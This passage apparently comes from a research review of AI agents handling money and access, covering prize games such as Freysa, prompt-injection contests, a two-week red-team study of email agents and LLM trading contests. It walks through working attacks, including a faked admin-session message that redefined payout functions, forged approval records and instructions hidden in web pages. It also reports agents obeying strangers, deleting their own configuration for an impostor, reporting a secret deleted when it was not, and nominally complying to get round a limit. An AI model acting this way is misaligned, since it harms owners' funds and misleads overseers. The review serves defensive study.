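Agents waste some of their effort by duplicating each other's work. On the day of the 2026 event, two agents announced the same sheet of instructions for helpers, and AI Digest says this happened several times that day. Agents also encourage each other to plan too much. In one discussion Kozobarich describes, each agent praised the last suggestion and added another, and within five minutes an idea for a scavenger hunt had grown into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard.

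Errors do more damage when agents copy them, because agreement makes them look like facts. Every agent lost more than eight hours to the contact list. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software made other agents doubt their own computers. Human corrections don't always help. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist, and when people told them so, they took the correction for gaslighting. One agent later described this in a history of the Village as the moment when they chose to trust their collective experience, so any agent that relies on that history will take the mistake for an achievement.

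Sharing information helped agents in the week they played computer games. Agents announced which games they were doing well at, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have on their own. When the organisers repeated the goal without shared messages, each agent stuck with the first game it had tried. Few other findings from the Village include a comparison.

The group can also correct an agent's false beliefs. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent weeks convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. The organisers made helping it the week's goal. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the other agents persuaded it to run basic network tests, which disproved the theory, and that it withdrew its claims the same afternoon. The tests probably mattered as much as the persuasion, since this agent had a long record of misreading its own situation.

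Some agents have tried to measure the value of teamwork themselves. They compared code reviews by one agent, by an unstructured pair and by a team with assigned roles. In the first sessions, every arrangement scored 525 out of 550 because the tasks were too easy. They then moved on to a harder task with ten bugs. AI Digest records that an agent from one team posted its suspected bugs in the public chat, where the competing pair could read them.

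## Freysa and other tests of talking an agent out of money or access

In a prize game, an agent guards money or a secret, and strangers try to talk it into giving it up. The organisers pay anyone who succeeds, so these games attract more determined attackers than the office shop did, where people tricked the agent mostly for fun and got a free snack or a good story. The games reveal little about how an agent would run a business for months, but they produce a count of failed attempts, which the shops never did.

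### Freysa's first game

Freysa started on 22 November 2024. The agent controlled a pot of ether and could call two functions. One sent the whole pot to the person who had just messaged it, which ended the game, and the other refused the transfer. Under its instructions, sending the money counted as failure whatever anyone told it, and nothing could change this rule. Willison, who is sceptical of challenges built around a hidden prompt, points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that the instructions and source code were public, so players could study them.

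Players paid for each message. The first cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with every message, up to a maximum of $4,500. The pot received 70% of each fee. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* suggests that the other 30% went to the developers. It also quotes the agent as saying, in an email interview the developers arranged, that half of that 30% went back to players and half paid for later games.

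The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported that 195 people sent 482 messages. Some posed as security auditors, and others tried philosophy or appeals to emotion. The last message won the pot of $47,316. Under the published price rule, 482 messages would cost about $53,000 in total, and the pot's 70% share would be about $37,000. The other $10,000 or so presumably came from starting money or a rise in the price of ether.

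### When a message was worth its price

The last message cost about $449. An attempt breaks even when

chance of success × prize = price of the message

so the break-even chance was 449 ÷ 47,316, or about 0.95%. A player who gave an idea a 2% chance could expect $946 on average for $449. But only one message in 482 succeeded, about 0.2%, and at that rate the same message was worth just $98. Paying for a late message made sense only for people who thought their idea was nearly five times better than the average attempt.

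Late in the game, the chance of success a player needed to break even hardly changed. The price and the pot were both growing by about 0.78% per message, so the ratio of price to pot was approaching 0.0078 ÷ 0.7, or 1.1%. But the amount a player stood to lose kept rising. Even a failed message had some value, because if nobody won before the deadline, the last person to write would generally get the largest share of the pot.

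### How the winning message worked

The winner, known as p0pular.eth, began the message by imitating the text that might appear when one session ends and an administrator opens another, which made the rest seem authoritative. The player repeated that the agent had to protect the pot, rather than arguing with the rule, and then redefined the two functions, claiming that the approving one was for money coming in and the refusing one for money going out. Finally, the player offered to donate $100.

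Under those definitions, approving the donation was the right thing to do. The agent called the approval function, and the software sent the whole pot to the player without checking whether the $100 had arrived.

Like the Freysa message, the forged board documents in the Wall Street Journal newsroom gave the agent false information about its situation and left its goal unchanged. A stronger rule against sending money would probably not have helped Freysa much, because the message implied that the agent wasn't sending any. A function name that could only mean "pay out the pot" might have helped more.

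### Later rounds and similar contests

For the second Freysa game, the developers cut the maximum fee to $20 because high fees had frightened people off. A player won $12,920 in much the same way as before. In the third game, players had five messages to get the agent to say "I love you", and its instructions started out hidden and became public over seven days. The winner received $20,843. This game tested charm more than security, because the agent broke no rule by saying the words.

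Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes the fourth game, held in February 2025, in which more than 1,200 AI "twins", each representing a player, competed for influence over one another on a private social network. The prize was over $200,000. The players mostly watched, though some edited their twin's profile to steer what it posted. Rumours spread that a well-known hacker had broken in, but nobody confirmed them.

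Attackers did worse in an email contest in early 2026. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes giving an OpenClaw agent a file of secrets and about 15 lines of security instructions, then publishing its email address. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails, including fake emergencies, fake compliance audits and a message supposedly from the agent's future self. The total later reached 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked.

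The conditions favoured the agent. It had instructions not to reply without permission, so attackers could not adjust their approach to its answers. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory notes that this was probably a coordinated security exercise. It also began skipping emails that looked like attacks, which an agent handling real customers could not safely do. A Hacker News user objected that the agent saw many attempts each time it checked its mail, so the clumsy ones may have helped it spot the subtle ones. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous. The newsroom experiment supports him, since the reporter who persuaded the shop's agent needed about 140 messages.

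Two larger contests tested many models at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Its 464 participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read during an ordinary task. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user didn't reveal it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the agent's conversation beforehand, which real attackers usually can't.

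In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks made on a simulated bank's payment agent during a public contest. Nobody won the $5,000 top prize, but the software did not let the agent pay anyone at that level, so the unclaimed prize is evidence about the software, not the model. Uchibeke then replayed all the attacks on 14 models.

### One loss in 482 attempts

The table shows how often attackers succeeded. The rates are not a ranking, because the tasks and the attackers differed.

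| Contest | What counted as success | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first game | Agent releases the pot | 482 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Irarrázaval's email agent | Agent reveals the secret | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Uchibeke's replays, without a check in code | Payment to a forbidden recipient | 76,842 | 140 | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan contest | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | About 272,000 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

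Freysa's result can be read as strong resistance. The agent, which ran on a 2024 model with no special defences, turned down 481 paid attempts by people who could read its instructions before one succeeded. For a shop agent, giving away one can of cola in every 482 attempts would be a very good result.

But Freysa lost everything it had, and attackers need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

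1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the lowest in the Gray Swan contest, there would be a 91% chance of at least one success in 482 attempts. The game stopped at the first success, so 482 is the number of attempts it took for the agent to fail. That number alone is a poor guide to the underlying success rate. If every message had the same chance of succeeding, any chance from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 19,000 would be consistent with the result.

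In practice the messages did not all have the same chance of succeeding, and later ones cost enough to discourage idle attempts. Skill also varied widely in the other contests. In Uchibeke's replays, the 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of 790 sessions, and a single session accounted for 67 of them. A low average rate therefore offers little protection against someone who has found a method that works. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in the Gray Swan contest kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers there did not run out of ideas.

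The harsher reading suits an agent that can lose everything in one irreversible transfer while attempts are cheap, and the kinder reading suits an agent whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse. Even for the email agent, which had no successful attacks in 6,000 similar attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) was surprised by the result and credits developers' training against such attacks, but he still advises against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

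### Two weeks of attacks on agents with email and files

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six OpenClaw agents that had much more to guard than the one thing each agent protected in the prize games. Each had its own cloud computer, long-term memory and access to a chat server. The agents also used email, and they could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and most of them did not own the agent they were dealing with.

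Many failures came from agents obeying people who had no authority over them. The agents carried out most seemingly harmless requests from non-owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

Impersonation also worked against one agent. When a researcher copied its owner's display name in an existing chat, the agent detected that the account was different. In a new private chat, which had no record of the first attempt, it accepted him as its owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files at his request.

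Pressure worked even without a false identity. An agent called Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other people. Its owner reversed this with one message. The researchers suspect that training in helpfulness made the agent easy to exploit, which is also Anthropic's explanation for the giveaways in its shop. The complaint was probably harder for the agent to dismiss because it was justified.

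Agents caused some of the damage by choosing disproportionate solutions. Someone asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation, it disabled its own email client and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In another test, two agents told to respond to each other kept talking for at least nine days.

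The agents also held firm in several cases:

- One refused more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake system settings and authority tags, a relative of the trick that beat Freysa.
- One would not forge an email's sender, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise.
- One had revealed private emails but refused to alter the stored records.
- Two rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts.

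The last of these was less impressive than it looks. The agents reached the right conclusion, but they confirmed their owner's identity by asking the account that was supposedly compromised, and an impostor in control of it would have given the same answer.

Two agents on the same model could also react differently to the same request. When a researcher asked two Claude agents, Mira and Doug, to move a file, Mira agreed and Doug refused. The agents later compared notes, and Doug warned Mira about the pattern. They then agreed on a more cautious policy. Agents in the AI Village, by contrast, had often passed mistakes to one another.

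Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They did not record every failed attack, and several people had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Many of the worst cases involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but the study did not compare models, and researchers may have attacked Ash more. Humans started most of the agents' actions, partly because the heartbeats were unreliable, so the study is weak evidence about agents left alone, though it is good evidence about agents that many people can write to.

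### Customers, sellers, attackers and other agents

Across the experiments, four groups have manipulated agents, and each exploits a different part of the agent's job:

| Who | Usual approach | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Shop customers | Ask for a favour and keep asking | Discounts and free stock |
| Sellers | Send an offer, an inflated quote or a second bill | Agents often paid twice for the same data |
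| Paid attackers | Study the rules, then invent authority or facts | Freysa's whole pot |
| Other agents | Pass on instructions or shared files | A transfer worth about $150,000 |

Customers rarely need to lie, because an agent is supposed to consider requests like theirs, and its mistake is to grant too many. Sellers are harder to ignore, because reading offers is part of a buyer's job. The café agent Mona, for example, accepted offers that arrived by email. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models as buyers of financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents paid again for data they already had in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to, and they accepted a price above the published list in 60 of 343 cases. They could have avoided both mistakes by checking their receipts and the price list.

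Some attackers plant instructions in web pages instead of messaging an agent directly. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get visiting agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Telling an agent to be careful with strangers' messages may not protect it from such a site, because the text is part of a page the agent chose to read.

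An agent can relay an outsider's request so that it seems to come from a partner. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attacker who asked the chatbot Grok to decode a message. Grok passed the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, which had access to a crypto wallet and sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. In the two-week study, Ash agreed to keep its rules in a document that a non-owner could edit, and later followed harmful rules the non-owner had added. Ash also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

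### Failures of judgement and failures of permissions

An agent shows poor judgement when it misuses a power it needs for its job, as when Mona, who needed to order supplies, bought 3,000 gloves. Permissions fail earlier, when the operator gives the agent a power it doesn't need or lets the wrong people use its powers. This happened in the two-week study, where the email agents did not need to run commands for just anyone who wrote to them.

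A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent all its tokens, reportedly by mistake. Its operator estimated they were worth about $450,000. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have prevented nearly all of the loss, whether the cause was persuasion, carelessness or a software bug.

An instruction in a prompt can't offer the same assurance, because the model receives the operator's rule and the attacker's message as text in the same context window, and its output depends on both. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of such systems. A check in code runs after the model requests an action. It can compare the requested recipient and amount with a fixed list and block the payment if they don't match. The check doesn't receive the conversation, so a persuasive argument has no effect on it.

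In Uchibeke's replays, models without a check in code made 140 payments to recipients that the rules did not allow. With the check, they made none in 69,297 runs, while 25,370 runs still included a permitted payment. The models requested payments about as often with the check as without it, so it did not make them more careful. Uchibeke's company makes the check, and a correctly written list of allowed recipients should block all others almost by definition. The replays included no ordinary customers, so they don't show how often the list would obstruct honest business.

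At one level of the same experiment, 809 attacks got all 14 models to pay an approved recipient when no check was running. A check against a list of approved recipients would not have blocked these payments, and Uchibeke did not judge whether the senders were entitled to them. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stopped the free-for-all in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, however many documents the reporters forged, but it would not have kept Mona from buying too many gloves from a legitimate supplier.

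*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) sensibly recommends placing spending caps and lists of approved recipients as close to the wallet as possible, and using logs, warning thresholds and sometimes a person for judgements such as whether a permitted recipient is appropriate. A person can help only if the agent recognises an unusual request or the software flags it.

The attacker also must not be able to change or bypass the limits. In the Bankrbot case, the attacker raised Grok's permissions by giving its wallet a digital membership token before sending the coded message. Irarrázaval's agent could send emails at any time because its no-reply rule was only an instruction.

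### How newer models fare

Training against manipulation has improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. In Uchibeke's replays, five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, even when no code checked the payments. The replayed attacks were written for a different agent, though, and nobody adapted them to the new models.

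Older tricks still worked on some recent models. One group of attacks in the replays used a forged record showing that the agent's own verification tool had approved the recipient. Like Freysa's winning message, the record supplied a false fact instead of arguing against the rule. These attacks succeeded on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, but on none of the Claude or Gemini models. They produced 111 forbidden payments when Uchibeke replayed the full conversation, but only one when he replayed just the last message. Contests limited to single messages may therefore make agents look safer than they are.

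Products in daily use were also vulnerable. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI agent security*, that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

The November 2026 results from Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of model matters. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest sellers or similar traps, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it already had, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. The purchases were tiny, each model tried each task only once, and the researchers' company runs a gateway through which agents use models and pay for data. Still, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. An operator who switches to a cheaper model from the same developer could lose most of the protection against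 such traps.

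## Trading agents with real money

In Alpha Arena, a trading contest run by the startup Nof1, four of the six agents lost between 31% and 63% of their money. Strangers could not write to the agents, so nobody could talk them into giving the money away, as a player did with Freysa. Trading suits software well because cryptocurrency markets supply data around the clock. But over a few weeks, an account balance reflects luck much more than skill, even though it looks like a clearer score than anything a shop or a fundraiser produces.

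### Six models with $10,000 each

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes an experiment in which six models each traded with $10,000 on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1. Every two to three minutes, the scaffold sent each model the same instructions, the latest prices and trading volumes for six cryptocurrencies, and the state of its account. The model could then open, hold or close a position. It received no news, and its only record of earlier decisions was its open positions and the exit plans it had written for them.

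The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price rising (going long) or falling (going short) without owning the coin. Leverage lets traders hold a position larger than the money they put up, which multiplies gains and losses. At 20 times leverage, the contest's maximum, a trader loses the entire stake if the price moves 5% in the wrong direction.

On 19 October, Claude's account was worth $10,259 and it bought bitcoin contracts worth about $67,000, so small price changes had a large effect on its balance. It set a profit target of $111,000 per bitcoin and a stop-loss of $106,361, the price at which the position would close to limit losses. The scaffold prompted Claude 443 times over the next 16 hours, and Claude kept the position each time. Bitcoin then rose to the target, less than 3% above the purchase price, and Claude made about $1,800 before fees,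 or 18% of its account. A 1.5% fall would have triggered the stop-loss and lost 10% of the account.

News reports disagree about the final balances:

| Model | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

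The first column is derived from the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* took its figures from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's website showed even worse results. Protos' figures are probably the final ones, because they match the percentages in 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review published on the Chinese portal Sina a year later. The balances of the two profitable models are the same in both the Protos and ForkLog reports, so those models may have closed their positions by the time Azhang posted, while the other four accounts were still changing in value. Both reports rank Qwen first and GPT-5 last.

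The results depended heavily on the end date. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. A week later, Qwen had lost most of its gain and DeepSeek nearly all of it.

### Trading styles, fees and wording

Nof1 was more interested in how the models traded than in which one won. In its test runs and the early part of the season, Claude rarely went short, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Gemini made 238 trades over the season, compared with 43 for Qwen and 38 for Claude. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the most confidence in them, but the models' reported confidence seemed unrelated to their results.

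Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, despite trading rarely. Fees depend on position size, so Qwen paid about $38 per trade and Gemini about $6. Without fees, Qwen's profit would have been about $3,900 instead of $2,232.

Fees had been an even bigger problem in the test runs, when the agents kept taking gains too small to cover them. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan for every position, encourage fewer and larger trades, and tie the size of a trade to the model's confidence. Azhang said after the season that each model had "something like an investing 'personality'". That may be true, but Qwen's large bets also fit the instruction to bet more when confident, since Qwen nearly always reports high confidence.

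Small changes in wording had large effects. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest, but several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt explained the order, and so mistook a rising market for a falling one or the reverse. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. Another test version allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about the limit in its reasoning, then used a planning tool to make a nominal change and went back to holding.

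The contest therefore tested each model together with one particular prompt. A different prompt might have changed the rankings, and Nof1 acknowledges that they varied between its runs.

### Later seasons

Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four contests, or $320,000 in total. They now traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks such as Tesla and Nvidia. One contest was a baseline, one imposed strict stop-losses, one showed each model its rivals' balances and ranks, and one allowed more leverage.

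ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the models lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results and 12.1% across all four contests, according to 新浪网.

The models' trading styles did not carry over well. Qwen, one of the least active traders in the first season, made 1,418 trades in one of the new contests, while Grok 4.20 made 158 under the same prompt. The market, the prompts and some of the model versions had changed, so it is unclear which change made Qwen trade more. The results suggest that a model's behavior in one setting is a poor guide to how it will trade in another.

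Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to enter its own models, with web search and more time to reason. SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million investment in Nof1 in May 2026, says the losses confirmed the company's thesis that current models need purpose-built training to trade well. Nof1 has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it intends to sell such models. The contests included no specially trained models, so they can't show that training would help.

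### How long a trading test must run

Suppose that a strategy really is good, and that its average yearly return divided by its volatility is 1. Volatility here means the standard deviation of yearly returns. Few investors keep up a ratio of 1 for long. After T years, the expected total return has grown in proportion to T, but the typical random swing has grown only in proportion to √T, provided that returns in different periods are independent. The t-statistic compares the two:

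t = (average yearly return × T) ÷ (volatility × √T) = ratio × √T

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck. For a strategy with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1, the expected t-statistic is the square root of the trial's length in years. That is about 0.2 after 17 days and 2 after four years, and even after four years the strategy would fall short of 2 about half the time. To have an expected t-statistic of 2 after 17 days, a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio above 9.

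Checking prices every three minutes does not give an agent a new independent bet each time. An agent that holds a leveraged position in bitcoin all day is making one bet, however often the scaffold prompts it to reconsider. The agents also traded the same six coins, whose prices tend to move together.

In *Zero alpha*, Magnus Ross (2025) simulated traders that bought and sold at random, using the same coins as the Alpha Arena models and similar leverage. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had by late October, when it had doubled its money. But Alpha Arena had six entrants, and people paid attention to the leader. If each of six random traders independently has a 10% chance of such a result, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Ross had planned to publish while the leaders were still ahead, but the market turned before he finished. The final results looked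 no better than random trading.

The evidence that such agents lose money as a group is stronger than the evidence about which of them is best. Fees reduce every account's balance with each trade, so their effect shows up sooner than that of skill. 新浪网 also cites a comparison of 11 live trading platforms for AI models, in which the median model made money on only two. The 32 results of Season 1.5 are weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be, because they all come from the same two weeks.

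### From a user's wishes to a settled trade

In Alpha Arena, a company traded with its own money. DX Terminal Pro ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026 with money from 3,505 users. Each user funded a vault, an account controlled by software on a public blockchain. Its agents all ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens with joke names and no underlying business.

Suppose an owner wants to buy a token called FEET if its price falls by 20%. The owner writes this as a high-priority strategy, sets the five sliders, and caps any single purchase at 10% of the vault's available ether. The system records these settings on the blockchain. About every five minutes, the software reads the latest settings and combines them with market prices, the vault's holdings and the agent's recent decisions in a single prompt. The prompt also sets the order of precedence: hard limits,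 high-priority strategies, medium-priority strategies, the sliders, and low-priority suggestions.

The model outputs one action and a short reason. If FEET has fallen far enough and the action is to buy, separate software submits the trade only if the token is on the approved list, the vault has enough ether, the amount is under the cap, and the trade would not move the price too much. The agent's operator can swap tokens in the vault but cannot withdraw money or change the owner's settings.

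Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of the submitted trades settled. That figure excludes requests that the checks had already rejected, and it doesn't measure whether the trades made money. Their logs are more useful because they link the owner's settings, the prompt, the model's reasoning and the final trade. If an agent misses a purchase, the researchers can see whether the owner gave contradictory instructions, the model misread them, or a check correctly blocked the order.

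### What changes to the prompt did

Before the launch, the team went through 24 versions of the prompt in about three weeks. It tested them on thousands of agents and on 3,000 saved situations, so that it could compare two prompts on the same market and portfolio. Three of the failures it found were:

| Failure | Change to the prompt | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents justified sales with invented rules, such as "Rule A" | Told them that past decisions are not precedents, and banned invented rules | From 57% to 3% of sales |
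| Agents stayed out of the market because of the 2.3% fee | Mentioned the fee together with typical daily price moves of 10–50% | From 32.5% to under 10% of decisions not to trade |
| Agents sold a token due for elimination, though its holders would receive compensation | Explained the compensation before the price crash | Share of funds invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |

The position of a sentence could matter more than its content. When the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned the fee in 3% of their reasoning. When the team moved the same sentence to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74%.

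The team gave agents a minimum share of turns to sit out, based on the owner's setting for trading activity, but the agents treated these minimums as targets. Agents on the highest setting traded on 8.3% of turns, less often than those on the middle setting, who traded on 10.7%. After the team replaced the numbers with comparisons, agents on higher settings traded more often, as intended.

These tests are the best evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the prompt and kept much else the same. A Claude model labelled the agents' reasoning, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement. The last row of the table shows that agents invested more of the available money, which is an improvement only if the investments are worth making.

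### Three weeks with users' ether

The team did not change the prompt or the checks during the live run. The sliders worked roughly as intended. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8% of turns, and agents on the highest traded on 16.8%. The trade-size slider raised the typical purchase from about 2% of available ether to about 95%.

A later paper by the same group, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the median vault returned 0.492 times what its owner had put in, a loss of about half. Only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Owners nevertheless withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether deposited, or 92%. The median loss and the high total withdrawn are compatible if large vaults did better than small ones, or if many owners withdrew ether that their agents had never spent.

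Fees account for some of the losses. At 2.3% per trade, they came to roughly $460,000 on about $20 million in trading. An agent that bought a token and then sold it needed its price to rise almost 5% to break even.

Herding probably made things worse. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought FEET within an hour. The agents could not communicate with each other, but they all ran on the same model and received the same market data. Each purchase also made the token look more popular to the next agent. The team counted 3,878 times when at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes.

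The fix for invented rules was also less complete in the live run than the tests suggested. Over the 21 days, the share of trades in which agents relied on fabrications fell from 13.3% to 6.1%, but for decisions not to trade it stayed between 41% and 54%. These figures may not measure the same thing as the 3% reported in the tests, but the problem clearly remained.

Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as an exit price, ended in profit 4.2 times as often as owners who only asked the agent to outperform. The owners' knowledge of trading may explain this as much as the instructions do, since someone who knows how to set an exit price probably also knows more about trading.

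### A second fleet, mostly on paper

The later paper combines DX Terminal Pro with a second system from the same group, which ran from June to August 2026 and was still running when the researchers collected their data. Users created between 500 and 599 agents to trade leveraged contracts on Hyperliquid. Most agents traded at live prices using paper accounts that started with an imaginary $10,000. Only six of 19 users had real money in the system, in positions of $14 to $2,000.

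The researchers analyse the paper accounts, which trade simulated money, and the real accounts as one population, so most results for this fleet come from simulated trading. The paper accounts also traded under easier conditions than the real ones. They always traded at the displayed price, never paid funding (a regular charge between traders with opposite positions), and lasted about twice as long before the system closed a losing position.

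In the first seven weeks, the fleet's closed trades lost $217,000 at a uniform fee, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Over four days in August, agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Only 15% of agents had a profitable week, compared with 53% of the humans. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders, and the comparison covers only a few days.

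Barton and colleagues found that the agents in both fleets could not predict whether prices would rise or fall any better than chance. Neither more information nor advice from a separate research agent helped. No group of agents, whether sorted by strategy, prompt or starting date, made a reliable profit.

The agents also managed risk badly. Their median leverage was 5 both in calm markets and in markets nearly six times as volatile. The system forcibly closed 205 of 6,400 positions because losses had used up nearly all the money behind them, and these positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. When agents calculated how far the price could move before a forced closure, they did not take smaller positions. Agents that stated this figure had positions forcibly closed more often, probably because they mentioned it when planning an aggressive trade.

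An automatic exit rule in the software would have helped more. When the researchers recalculated the trades with an exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result improved by 0.39% of the position, mostly because the rule avoided very large losses. Even so, none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable. An automatic exit, like the required price checks in Anthropic's shop, makes an agent rely less on remembering what to do.

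The software's display also influenced which coins the agents bought, and this is the clearest causal result in the paper. A list of the day's biggest gainers showed only the top three, and agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked, although the two were otherwise similar.

The group built both systems, operates the second and wrote both papers, and it wants to develop better trading agents. Its argument that the software around a model matters more than the model therefore supports its own work. The reported losses are more credible because a platform's owner has little to gain from saying that its users' agents lost money. The researchers also withdrew three earlier findings, including two claims that a particular group of agents was profitable.

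The researchers' checks for luck apply to Alpha Arena too. Two sets of agents with identical prompts finished about $3,500 apart. Moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn a $21 gain into an $88 loss. In another test, the researchers gave models each market situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90–95%. In a related test on 416 saved situations, three models' decisions were equally good within the margin of error, although one cost about 25 times as much to run as another.

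### Live prices without real money

Several research groups have tested models on live prices without risking money. This still avoids a common problem with testing trading strategies on old data, which is that the model may have seen the outcome during training. LiveTradeBench (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days and found that a high score on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not imply better trading.

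*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a US stock contest that ran from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. Each agent had a simulated $10,000 and could search for news and financial data. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose about 4.3%. The researchers concluded that strong general models struggle to turn their knowledge into profit, and blamed fragmented reasoning and a tendency to follow the market consensus. Seven weeks is too short to support that diagnosis, because a strategy with an annualized Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility) of 1 would have an expected t-statistic below 0.4 after that time.

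Models ranked very differently in a 2026 currency contest. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that each started with $100,000 and traded for six weeks on live prices. The school calls this live trading but does not say whether the money was real. Qwen gained 9.9%, while DeepSeek, the best model in the stock contest, came last with a loss of 15.1%. The two contests used different DeepSeek versions and different markets, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say whether DeepSeek's models are good at trading. The school warns against treating its results as a measure of long-term ability.

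### What real money added

Real money does little to change a model's motives, because the model receives its balance as text that looks the same whether or not the dollars exist. Real money also doesn't make a short test more conclusive, since the calculation above applies equally to real and simulated returns.

Using real money makes the trading record easier to trust. Anyone could check the trades in Alpha Arena on Hyperliquid's public ledger, and those in DX Terminal Pro on the blockchain. Real money also brought in users who could lose some of their own. They wrote instructions, changed them and withdrew their money, and researchers running a simulation would have had to invent that behaviour.

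How much trading with real money differs from a simulation depends on the market. In Alpha Arena, ten thousand dollars was far too little to move the price of bitcoin, even with leverage, so a careful simulation with live prices and realistic costs would probably have produced much the same results. In DX Terminal Pro, the agents' own trades largely set the prices. During the biggest sell-off of a token called POOPCOIN, there were 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. A simulation could have given every seller the displayed price, but in the live market each sale lowered the price for the next one.

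## Truth Terminal and Moltbook: agents on social media

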